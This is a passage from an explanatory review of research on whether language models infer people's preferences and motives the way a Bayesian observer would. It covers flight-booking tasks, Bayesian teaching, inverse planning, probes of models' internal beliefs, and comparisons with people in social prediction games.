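The further-trained models lost their advantage when players had a history with each other. Over four kinds of repeated game, the base models predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues saw the change within bargaining games, where the further-trained models predicted people better in 61 of 93 comparisons in the first round but only 4 of 86 from the second round on, once people had begun to respond to how the other player had treated them.

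## Learning preferences from a series of choices

Shapira and colleagues used bargaining games with real players, so nobody could calculate what an ideal observer should have concluded about the players after each round. Researchers can calculate this if they invent the person choosing and fix that person's preferences in advance. The main experiments of this kind are about flights and restaurants, not moral motives, but as in the rota example, an observer watches someone choose several times and has to infer what that person wants.

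### The flight task

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) has language models act as booking assistants for simulated travelers. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, each with a departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The traveler then tells the model whether it was right and which flight she chose. The model sees only her choices, not the preferences behind them.

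Each traveler has a hidden preference for each of the four features, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. On price, −1 is a strong wish for a cheap flight, 1 is a strong wish for an expensive one and 0 is indifference. The features themselves run from 0 to 1, and the traveler always picks the flight with the highest score:

score = sum over the four features of preference × value

Excluding the traveler who is indifferent to everything leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 travelers. The experiment uses them all equally often, so travelers who like long, expensive flights are as common as those who like short, cheap ones.

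After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

For comparison, they wrote a program called the Bayesian Assistant that does the inference exactly. It starts by treating all 624 travelers as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every traveler who would have chosen differently. It then averages the preferences of those who remain and recommends the flight that scores highest on that average.

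### One update by hand

Two rival hypotheses are enough to show how this works. A traveler who "wants cheap" has a preference of −1 on price and 0 on everything else. One who "wants fast" has −1 on duration and 0 on everything else. Suppose the first round offers these flights, with the rescaled values in brackets:

| Flight | Duration | Price | Score if she wants cheap | Score if she wants fast |
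|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 hr 15 min (0.5) | $100 (0) | 0 | −0.5 |
| B | 4 hr 24 min (0.2) | $730 (0.7) | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| C | 8 hr 18 min (0.4) | $370 (0.3) | −0.3 | −0.4 |

She takes flight B. This choice has probability 1 if she wants a fast flight and 0 if she wants a cheap one, because a traveler who wants a cheap flight would have taken A. The posterior probability that she wants a fast flight is therefore 1, whatever the prior was. If B had been both the cheapest and the fastest flight, the choice would have had probability 1 under both hypotheses, and the odds would have stayed the same. The Bayesian Assistant has 624 travelers to consider and needs more rounds, because many mixed preferences remain possible after each choice. For example, someone who likes both speed and high prices would also have taken B.

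The simulated travelers always choose their best flight, but a language model might reasonably assign some probability to mistakes. Suppose it assigns a probability of 80 percent to a traveler's best flight and 10 percent to each of the others. A choice of B then favors "wants fast" by a likelihood ratio of 8. An observer who started at 9 to 1 in favor of "wants cheap" would give "wants fast" a probability of 0.47 after one such choice and 0.88 after two. Even an observer who started at 99 to 1 would reach 0.84 after three.

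The flight task is a poor test of conservatism, the tendency to give evidence too little weight. Travelers in the task never choose by mistake, so every likelihood is 0 or 1 for an observer who knows this. If she gives evidence half its proper weight, she raises each likelihood to the power 0.5, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. She would therefore do exactly as well as the Bayesian Assistant. If a model does badly on this task, simple underweighting can't be the only cause.

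### Accuracy after one round and after five

| | After round 1 | After round 5 | After round 5, using stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 | 48 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 | 57 |
| People | 39 | 47 | 45 |
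| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 | – |

*Percentage of correct recommendations in the flight task.*

The Bayesian Assistant gained 23 points between the first round and the fifth. The smallest models gained almost nothing and stayed close to chance. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, more than people did, so an untrained model can learn from a traveler's choices. But Llama 3 70B finished about where the Bayesian Assistant was after one round. The comparison with people is rough because the 720 human participants advised only 48 of the 624 travelers.

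For the last column, Qiu and colleagues asked the models directly what they believed, with questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" They then used the Bayesian Assistant's rule to turn the answers into recommendations. For four of the five models they report, these recommendations were better than the model's own. Gemma 2 9B's own recommendations agreed with its stated beliefs only 46 percent of the time. For Qwen 2.5 7B the figure was 21 percent, which is worse than chance.

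### The assumption that everyone wants the cheapest flight

Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), two of the researchers, write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The models' stated beliefs only partly support this. Before seeing any choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro did tend to assume that the traveler preferred cheap, short and early flights. Gemma 2 9B mostly answered that the traveler had no preference, except for a moderate preference for fewer stops. The study's clearest example of the cheapest-flight rule comes from its human participants, 60% of whom recommended the cheapest flight to a traveler who cared about leaving early and didn't care about price.

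The models' accuracy is better evidence that they assume a traveler has typical preferences. Gemma 2 9B was correct about 60 percent of the time for simulated travelers whose preferences matched what real people had reported, compared with 37 percent for all simulated travelers. Its accuracy also fell as a traveler's preferences moved further from the model's stated prior.

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the simulated travelers with 500 real people. The untrained models now did well before they saw any choices and didn't improve afterwards. When the researchers scored Gemma 2 9B against these people's stated preferences, its accuracy even fell over the rounds. A study that used only ordinary travelers would have made these models look good at understanding people, although they learned very little about each individual.

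### Training on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues next trained three of the small models further on 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each traveler. In one version, the assistant in the conversations always recommended the flight the traveler wanted. In the other, it gave the same recommendations as the Bayesian Assistant, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The researchers call the second method Bayesian teaching.

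| Task and model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights: Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights: Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights: Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels: Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels: Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels: Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Shopping: Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Shopping: Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
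| Shopping: Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

*Percentage correct in the final round. All training used flights only.*

Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, which were often wrong, worked better than training on the correct answers. One possible reason is that the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences the traveler hasn't revealed yet, so the model can't learn to derive it from the conversation, whereas the Assistant's guess depends only on the choices so far. In theory, training on enough correct answers should also teach the model to follow the Bayesian probabilities, because that is the best way to predict the answers from incomplete evidence. However, Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added more training examples.

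They also tested two other explanations for the gain. The first was that the wrong guesses helped by making the training data more varied, but Gemma reached only 45 percent when trained on correct answers with random errors mixed in 40 percent of the time. The second was that the model benefited because the Bayesian Assistant started from the right prior, with all travelers equally likely. That prior helped, but most of the gain remained without it. The trained model reached 71 percent when the assistant started from Gemma's own prior, and 66 percent when it started from a prior that reversed Gemma's.

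The skill carried over to hotels, which have different features, and to a shopping task with real product descriptions. Models trained directly on shopping still did better there, at 81 to 84 percent. The gains show that small models can learn from a series of choices, so neither their size nor their basic design explains the flat results before training.

The trained Gemma even outperformed its teacher, the Bayesian Assistant, when the simulated travelers made mistakes in 10 to 60 percent of their choices. The Assistant assumes that travelers never make mistakes and is ideal only when that is true. Otherwise, a single mistake can make it permanently rule out a traveler's true preferences. Similarly, someone judging a colleague from five weekends shouldn't let one untypical weekend settle the matter.

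### A walk past three restaurants

Flight choices show preferences fairly directly. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) introduces a task in which the observer also has to consider what the person knew. A man walks through a food court with a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. Restaurants are nearly always open, but he can't be sure until he gets close. He passes the Chinese restaurant, which is open, and keeps walking until he can see that the Japanese one is closed. Then he turns around and eats at the Chinese one.

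He apparently wanted Japanese food most. He must also prefer Chinese to Mexican, because he ate Chinese food when both restaurants were open. An observer who looked only at where he ate would conclude that Chinese was his favorite.

Gelpí and colleagues built a hybrid form of inverse planning that divides the inference between a language model and an ordinary program. For each hypothesis about the man's tastes, the language model estimates how likely he would be to make each possible move. After each move, the program uses these estimates to update the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule.

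GPT-4o generated 20 hypotheses, and each started with a probability of 5 percent. After the walk, the hybrid assigned 48.4 percent to the correct one (Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican). GPT-4o alone assigned it 1.2 percent when asked for the probabilities directly and 11.9 percent when told to think step by step.

Converted to odds, these averages show that the walk multiplied the hybrid's odds on the correct hypothesis by about 18. The factor was 2.6 with step-by-step prompting and 0.23 when GPT-4o answered directly. A factor below 1 means the model moved away from the truth, which conservatism can't explain. ReAct and Reflexion, which are more elaborate prompting methods, made GPT-4o more confident that the man liked Chinese food best, as if only his final choice counted.

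If the Japanese restaurant is open, the same walk is evidence against a preference for Japanese food, since a man who wanted it would have gone in. In this case, the hybrid assigned a probability of only 0.3 percent to the Japanese-first hypothesis. It assigned 41.8 percent to three hypotheses that fit aimless behavior, such as choosing at random, compared with 12.6 percent when GPT-4o answered directly.

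### Which step goes wrong

In a second study, Gelpí and colleagues compared seven language models with an optimal model on ten walks. In the optimal model, the walker expects each restaurant to be open with probability 0.95 and makes a random move 1 percent of the time. In one variant of the hybrid, the language model also calculated the posterior from the prior and its own table of likelihoods.

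| | Hybrid, program applies Bayes' rule | Hybrid, language model computes posterior | All steps in one prompt | "Think step by step" | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
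| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

*Correlation between each method's probabilities and those of the optimal model.*

GPT-4o did as well when it calculated the posterior itself as when the program did. It could therefore estimate the likelihoods and combine them, but it didn't do this when the researchers asked only what the man liked. Gemma 2 and GPT-3.5 no longer agreed at all with the optimal model when they had to calculate the posterior themselves. Their likelihoods were probably worse than GPT-4o's too, because their correlations stayed below 0.7 even when the program did the arithmetic.

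Gelpí and colleagues also measured how far apart the probabilities were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For GPT-4o it was 0.015 with the standard hybrid, 0.011 when the language model computed the posterior, and 0.112 for direct answers. So with the hybrid, GPT-4o's updates were about the right size as well as in the right direction.

Their last example is closer to everyday life. Carol wants to book a birthday dinner for her coworker Alice and has watched her choose lunch four times. Three of those choices reveal little about what Alice likes. For example, one day she is ill and needs something plain, and on another she is in a small town that has only fast food and donuts. She acts on her tastes only once, when she picks Thai food.

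The hybrid put 37 percent of its probability on two true hypotheses about Alice, that she loves Thai food and that she loves Indian food. When asked directly, the model gave them 5 percent and put 62 percent on comfort food, cheap meals and simple home cooking. It treated choices that circumstances had forced on Alice as evidence of her tastes.

### Explaining a flat learning curve

A model's recommendations may not improve over five rounds because its prior is too strong for five choices to overcome, because it fails to work out how likely each choice would be under different preferences, or because it forms a reasonable belief about the traveler but doesn't use it. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, but some of the additional tests can.

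A strong prior is the easiest explanation to test, because enough evidence should overcome it. Qiu and colleagues extended the task to 30 rounds for Gemma 2 9B, and its accuracy was still 37 percent. Suppose only ten of the choices distinguished "wants fast" from "wants cheap", each with a likelihood ratio of 8. Together they would multiply the odds by about a billion, which is enough to overcome any reasonable prior.

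Another test varied how much each choice revealed. Qiu and colleagues measured this by the change in the log probability of the traveler's true preferences:

information gain = log P(true preferences after the choice) − log P(true preferences before it)

After the most informative choices, the Bayesian Assistant was almost always right, while Gemma 2 9B did no better than after uninformative ones. A strong prior would slow learning from both kinds of choices, but the informative ones should still have helped more. Gemma's assumptions about typical travelers explain which travelers it does well with, but not why it fails to learn about the others.

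Poor likelihoods fit these results better. Gemma's stated beliefs were also far from ideal, since recommendations based on them reached only 48 percent. In one case Qiu and colleagues examined, it kept giving high probability to preferences that contradicted the traveler's choices. As in the rota example, a model that expected people to choose almost at random would behave much the same way, and an experimenter could tell the difference only by also asking for its likelihoods. GPT-4o gave good likelihoods when asked for them in the restaurant hybrid.

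The restaurant task also largely rules out the prior as an explanation, because the researchers listed the hypotheses and gave them equal starting probabilities. GPT-4o could have ignored those instructions and kept its own prior, but that wouldn't explain why its answers improved so much once it had to estimate the likelihoods one at a time.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether Gemma 2 9B could use a good belief by putting the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the traveler into the prompt in words. Gemma then only had to pick the flight that matched, but it was still right only 38 percent of the time. This makes its flat curve hard to interpret, because a model that can't choose the right flight when given the right description of the traveler would look flat however well it had learned. Its stated beliefs are therefore better evidence about its updating than its recommendations. *Bayesian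 Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about behavioral tests in general, and looks for the beliefs inside the models instead.

Most of these extra tests used a single small model from 2024. Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro improved somewhat over five rounds, and different factors may have limited their improvement.

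### Newer models

*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight task with three recent small models and up to 25 rounds. Without extra training, Gemma 4 4B was right 40.9 percent of the time, Qwen 3.5 4B 40.3 percent and Qwen 3.5 9B 41.7 percent. These models had up to five times as much evidence as the small models in the original study but were hardly more accurate.

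Hwang and colleagues then gave the untrained models a written description of each traveler's likely preferences, which a trained version of the same model had produced. Accuracy rose to 55.1, 48.8 and 53.6 percent. Unlike Gemma 2 9B, these models could partly use a belief they had failed to form on their own. The trained versions reached 62 to 76 percent, so the untrained models probably weren't using the descriptions fully.

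Hwang and colleagues tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest reasoning models of 2026. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gives a reason to expect those models to do better. In its task, a model gathers evidence over 2 to 15 rounds about which button is biased. All eight setups with extended reasoning improved as the evidence grew, by 40 points on average. Of the setups without any step-by-step reasoning, only one improved noticeably. Telling a model to think step by step helped much less than extended reasoning did, which may be why such a prompt raised Gemma 2 9B only from 37 to 39 percent on flights. But a button has no typical preferences, so the task doesn't show whether a reasoning model would abandon a mistaken assumption about a person.

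*Agentic-Priors* (2026) used real people's choices, for instance between cars, to compare a language model that had the earlier choices in its prompt with a Bayesian learner whose prior came from a language model. On four datasets, the language model fell further behind as the choices accumulated, by up to 17 points. On the others, it started lower but improved about as fast as the Bayesian learner. So a language model can learn from a person's behavior at a reasonable rate without special training, at least for some kinds of choice.

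### From preferences to motives

Preferences about flights are much simpler than moral motives. The traveler has no reason to hide what she wants, four numbers fully describe her preferences, and the model sees the right answer after each recommendation. By contrast, a colleague may share the bad shifts because she is kind, because the manager is watching or because she wants a favor later, and nobody tells the observer afterwards which motive it was.

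The mathematics would need little change, however. If price and duration were replaced with the chooser's own payoff and the other person's, the traveler's hidden preferences would closely resemble the weights in Stanley and colleagues' model of altruism. An experimenter could invent selfish and generous coworkers, show a language model their choices on the rota, and compare its beliefs with exact Bayesian beliefs after each week. None of the flight or restaurant experiments did this.

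They also used people whose preferences stayed the same, whereas the colleague on the rota might once have been generous and then changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 models on long conversation histories in which a user's preference changes. The models mostly failed to infer the change, even with all the relevant conversations in the prompt. Their wrong answers matched the user's old preference more often than chance would predict. Their answers depended little on how often the user had expressed the old or the new preference, which a Bayesian observer would normally take into account. In two comparisons, adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. Gemma's account of Stephan's motives also changed sharply when a sentence stated his grudge.

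## Beliefs about preferences inside fine-tuned models

After training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, small models recommended flights nearly as well as it did. They might have learned to work out what each traveler wants, or just a shortcut that usually leads to the same flight. The recommendations alone don't show which, because many beliefs about a traveler lead to the same choice among three flights.

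Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for the beliefs inside three versions of Gemma 2 9B from the flight experiments. One had no flight training. The guess-trained version had learned from the Assistant's guesses, and the answer-trained version from the flights the travelers really wanted. The researchers set four requirements, each more demanding than the last:

1. The model recommends what the Bayesian Assistant would recommend.
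2. Its activations contain the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes.
3. Its recommendations depend on those beliefs.
4. It turns the beliefs into a recommendation as the Assistant does, by favoring the flight with the highest expected score.

The third requirement resembles a condition set by Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They call an internal representation belief-like to the extent that the model uses it and it is accurate, coherent and uniform.

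### Recommending what the Assistant would

In the fifth round, the guess-trained model chose the same flight as the Assistant 84 percent of the time, and the answer-trained model 69 percent. The untrained model stayed near chance, which is one third. These figures measure agreement with the Assistant, which picks the traveler's true favorite only 81 percent of the time.

If a traveler's preferences don't change, the order of her choices shouldn't matter to a Bayesian observer. Neither shuffling the first four rounds nor making one of the traveler's choices random made a significant difference to either trained model. With three random choices, each model's odds of agreeing with the Assistant fell by about a third, leaving agreement at roughly 77 percent for one and 59 percent for the other. The Assistant also did worse, matching the traveler's true preference only 42 percent of the time.

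The guess-trained model's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52 percent to the Assistant's second choice and 17 percent to its last, compared with 48 and 26 percent for the answer-trained model. Both models erred more often when the Assistant rated the flights similarly, and this pattern was stronger in the guess-trained model.

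Both models were more decisive than the Assistant, giving their chosen flight an average probability of 0.74 and 0.72, compared with the Assistant's 0.46. The training examples showed only the Assistant's top choice, not its probabilities, so a good imitator would learn to answer decisively whether or not it was overconfident about the traveler.

### Beliefs in the middle layers

To test the second requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear probes, as Wu and Shi did for the whistleblower's motives. For each flight feature, a probe estimated the probability of each of the five possible preferences. The researchers compared these estimates with the Assistant's beliefs after four rounds (the prior for the fifth round) and after five rounds (the posterior).

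They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. A probe that gave all five preferences equal probability would score between 0.62 and 0.77 on the prior, depending on the feature. The guess-trained model reached 0.25 for the prior and 0.35 for the posterior, and the answer-trained model reached 0.40 and 0.45. The beliefs became readable from about layer 15 of 42, and most of the improvement came between layers 15 and 25.

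The probes found almost no information about the user's preferences in the model before fine-tuning. Yet when Qiu and colleagues asked that model to state the preferences, its answers pointed to the right flight well above chance. Either the probes missed the information, or the model inferred the preferences only when asked.

The evidence about updating is less direct. Tsvilodub and colleagues took the difference between the model's activations after the third and fourth rounds and used it to predict how far the Assistant's belief had moved. The predictions correlated with the true change at 0.59 for the guess-trained model and 0.53 for the answer-trained one. Both models' activations therefore contain some information about the size and direction of each update. But these correlations, like those for the candy rankings, can't show whether the models update conservatively.

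In the noisy conversations, where some of the traveler's choices were random, the beliefs the probes read from the guess-trained model were much more certain than the Assistant's. They matched the Assistant's well only after the researchers flattened them with an exponent of about 0.2, which shrinks log-odds to about a fifth. The researchers suspect the readings were too sharp because the probes had learned only from conversations without random choices. If the readings were accurate, they would suggest the opposite error, that the model gave unreliable choices far too much weight.

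More accurate beliefs were not associated with better choices across conversations. The divergence between the decoded belief and the Assistant's belief explained almost none of the variation in how far the model's choice probabilities were from the Assistant's. This could mean that the model didn't use its belief, or that the hard cases were ones where the flights scored almost equally and an accurate belief helped little. The researchers had to change the belief to distinguish between these explanations.

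### Changing the belief to see if the answer follows

Suppose an experimenter wants the model to treat a traveler as someone who likes long flights. Tsvilodub and colleagues took the 500 training conversations in which the Assistant was most convinced of this preference and averaged the model's activations over them. They then mixed the average into a new conversation:

new activation = 0.5 × original activation + 0.5 × average activation

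They did this just after the traveler's fourth choice, across about 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and eight neighboring layers. They also gave the Assistant the same belief directly, by setting the traveler's preference for duration to 1. The Assistant's recommendation changed in 31 to 38 percent of the 624 test conversations, depending on which belief they injected.

A model that uses its beliefs should switch to the Assistant's new flight in those conversations and keep its answer in the rest. The researchers averaged the success rates for the two groups, so a model that never changed its answer would score 0.5. The guess-trained model scored 0.77, and results were similar for all eight beliefs. Mixing in a random vector of the same size changed hardly any answers, so the effect came from the content of the injected belief.

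When the injection failed, the model usually kept its old answer. It changed its recommendation in 66 percent of the cases that required the smallest change in belief and in 88 percent of those that required the largest. When it changed its recommendation, it picked the right flight about 84 percent of the time, whatever the size of the change in belief.

The belief does not seem to be stored in any single place in the network. In trial runs that replaced the activations completely, changing four tokens in one layer produced 16 percent of the required switches, while changing 32 tokens in eight layers produced 96 percent. The larger edit also changed more answers that should have stayed the same, so the researchers settled on the half-and-half mixture. Steering of the kind Wu and Shi used scored at most 0.59.

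Injecting a belief into the upper layers had no effect, although probes could still read the belief there. Presumably, earlier layers had already used it. Probe readings alone would not have distinguished these upper layers from the layers where injection had an effect.

These effects are partial, unlike those in a simpler system. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that editing the belief represented in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, shifted its predictions by the amount Bayes' rule prescribes.

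The answer-trained model scored only 0.52, which Tsvilodub and colleagues take as a sign that it doesn't use its encoded beliefs. That conclusion seems too strong, because the model agreed with the Assistant more than twice as often as chance would predict, so it must have used some information about the traveler. The researchers also chose the layers and tokens for the edit by testing the guess-trained model, and the answer-trained model may use its beliefs elsewhere or in a different form.

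A further experiment tested how the guess-trained model combines the evidence. A Bayesian observer reaches the same posterior whether she updates after every choice or reviews all the choices at the end. The researchers blocked some of the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. Agreement with the Assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when the model could still use every earlier round at the end, and to 0.56 when it could use only the previous round and had to rely on a running estimate. The model apparently depends more on going back over the earlier rounds than on keeping a running estimate, though neither description fits it fully.

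### From a belief to a recommendation

For the fourth requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the beliefs their probes had decoded into the Assistant's program, much as Qiu and colleagues had done with stated beliefs. If the program using these decoded beliefs agrees with the Assistant more often than the model does, the model's activations contain information about the traveler that its recommendations don't fully use.

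| | Model's own recommendations | Program using the model's decoded beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, guess-trained | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B, answer-trained | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, guess-trained | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, answer-trained | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, guess-trained | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, answer-trained | 0.68 | 0.74 |

*Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant. The models' own figures for Llama and Qwen follow from the reported gains.*

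The program barely improved on guess-trained Gemma, so nearly all of that model's remaining error seems to come from its beliefs or from how accurately the probes read them. The program improved on answer-trained Gemma by 9 points, which means that model had learned more about the travelers than its recommendations showed.

The researchers also swapped beliefs between the two versions of Gemma. Injecting the guess-trained model's beliefs into the answer-trained model raised its score on the injection test from 0.52 to 0.61. The reverse swap lowered the guess-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs closed only about a third of the gap between the two models. The rest may come from how each model uses a belief. But the models were trained separately and might encode the same belief differently, so some of it could also have been lost in the transfer.

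Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the guess-trained model is about as Bayesian as its beliefs allow. The results for Gemma and Llama support this better than those for Qwen, where the program gained about as much with either kind of training. Injecting beliefs had a weaker effect in Llama than in Gemma, and almost none in Qwen. All three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the only task was booking flights. Nobody has run these tests on beliefs about whether someone is generous or selfish.

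### Stubborn answers and stubborn beliefs

If a model still calls the colleague on the rota generous after five selfish choices, it may not have changed its belief, or it may have changed it without using it in the answer. Asking the model directly doesn't always reveal which. When Qiu and colleagues asked guess-trained Qwen what the traveler wanted, the preferences it described led to the right flight only 36 percent of the time, hardly better than before training. Its own recommendations were right 68 percent of the time, so asking only about preferences would have missed what it had learned about the traveler.

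Assistants that remember their users also show a gap between recalling information and using it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users. The systems often did well when asked about a preference but poorly when they had to act on it. *Inside-Out* (2025) found a similar gap for factual knowledge. Scoring answers from three models' activations revealed on average 40 percent more knowledge than the models' outputs did.

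Larger models show both kinds of failure in games where they have to infer an opponent's strategy. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In four of five comparisons, the beliefs that probes decoded were more accurate than the ones the models stated. In about 95 percent of the repeated two-choice games, choosing the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model did. One reason was that the models favored the option labeled "A", even when their beliefs clearly supported "B".

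The 95 percent figure calls for some caution because a simple predictor working directly from the list of past moves estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe. The probe may therefore show little more than that the model tracked how often the opponent made each move. Still, the models didn't use that information well.

The same study comes close to measuring the weight b on evidence, because in some games the prompt gave how often each type of opponent would make each move. Sobotka and colleagues compared the change in a model's log-odds after each move with the change Bayes' rule requires. In Llama's decoded beliefs, the updates were about the right size in early rounds and too small later. This suggests that the belief itself became less responsive to evidence, although a probe that read it less accurately in later rounds could produce the same decline.

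Reasoning seems to help models use what they know. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a locked door. They measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move given the model's decoded belief about its situation. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the decoded belief became less precise. A probe identified the model's exact position 35 percent of the time before reasoning and 13 percent of the time afterwards.

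But a model that answers wrongly doesn't always hold the right belief internally. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a series of letters, one at a time, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. Without reasoning, the models did about as well as guessing and gave the last few letters far too much weight. With reasoning, they weighted all the letters almost equally. In their written reasoning, they went back over the letters and counted again, which suggests that they had never formed a running count. When the models answered without reasoning and were told after each of ten games whether they had been right, their answers became worse and more confident.

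## Comparisons with people in games and with motivated advice

Most of the tests in the last two sections compared language models with an exact Bayesian program. People would often fall short of that standard too, since they usually give evidence too little weight, so a model could miss it by a wide margin and still understand others about as well as a person does. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested models on two games that psychologists had already used to study how people infer motives such as greed and risk aversion. The models predicted players' choices almost as accurately as people do. But their accuracy didn't improve over the rounds, and they couldn't apply what they had seen of a player to a new game.

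### The Social Prediction Game

In each round of the Social Prediction Game, a player and a stranger each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 10 if they both cooperate and 5 if they both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets an amount T (for "temptation") and the cooperator gets an amount S (for "sucker's payoff"). T and S change every round, so the observer never sees the same game twice. She predicts what the player will do in 16 games and then moves on to another player.

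Each player follows a fixed motive. A greedy player thinks about the best possible outcome and defects whenever T is above 10. A risk-averse player thinks about the worst and defects whenever S is below 5.

| Game | S | T | Greedy player | Risk-averse player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Game | above 5 | below 10 | cooperates | cooperates |
| Snowdrift Game | above 5 | above 10 | defects | cooperates |
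| Stag Hunt | below 5 | below 10 | cooperates | defects |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | below 5 | above 10 | defects | defects |

*Choices of the two players. Each kind of game comes up four times in 16 rounds.*

Players with either of the two motives defect in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so defection there gives an observer no evidence about which motive a player has. The likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for cooperation in a Harmony Game. A single choice in a Snowdrift Game or Stag Hunt reveals the player's motive if players always act on their motives. If they depart from them one time in ten, that choice has a likelihood ratio of 9.

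### Human-level accuracy without learning

Suppose an observer knows that greedy and risk-averse people are both common but never works out which kind she is watching. She correctly predicts cooperation in the four Harmony Games and defection in the four Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the other eight games she guesses and is right half the time, so her average accuracy is 75 percent.

People do about as well. Vigil-Escalera, van Baar and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others' behavior*, gave the game to 127 people aged 10 to 20, who predicted greedy and risk-averse players correctly 74.5 percent of the time. A Bayesian observer who gave the two motives even odds and knew that players never make mistakes would have to guess only once, in the first informative game, and would average 97 percent. The human level is therefore low for this game,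 and an observer can reach it with a sensible prior and no learning.

The adolescents did learn, becoming modestly more accurate as the rounds went on (an odds ratio of 1.17 for time). Vigil-Escalera and colleagues also included two artificial players who reversed the human rules, for example by cooperating only when the temptation to defect was high. The observer who never learns would be right about these players only 25 percent of the time, and the adolescents were right 42.4 percent of the time, still worse than tossing a coin. They evidently came with strong expectations about human motives, and 16 rounds weren't enough to overcome them.

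An experimenter can look for learning in how accuracy changes over rounds and in how well a model predicts players with unusual motives. Average accuracy with ordinary players can't show whether a model is learning. The models that Shrestha and colleagues tested predicted players with human motives almost as accurately as people did but did not improve over the rounds, which is what a good prior with no updating would produce. Small models had equally flat learning curves in the flight task.

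Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognize statistical patterns in the players' choices, and suggest that the models may lack reasoning capabilities. A flat curve isn't enough to support that suggestion, because a model that had worked out the motive but didn't use it in its predictions would produce the same curve. The experiments on beliefs inside models found several such gaps between what a model had worked out and what it used.

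### Carrying a motive into a new game

In the Inspection Game, an employee who draws a fixed wage chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to pay for an inspection. An employee caught shirking loses the wage. A greedy employee shirks because shirking unnoticed pays best, while a risk-averse one works to avoid getting caught. An employer who has already watched the employee play the Social Prediction Game has never seen them work or shirk, so the employer can use those earlier moves only to infer the employee's motive.

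Adults can recognize a player's motive and use it in a new game. In van Baar (2021), participants who had learned a player's motives later played more strategically against that player. As employers, they would pay an average of $20.10 to inspect the greedy player and $15.11 to inspect the risk-averse one. The models couldn't recognize the player's motive and use it in the new game. An observer with a fixed prior would have the same trouble, because she would think the same of both players and have no reason to inspect one more than the other.

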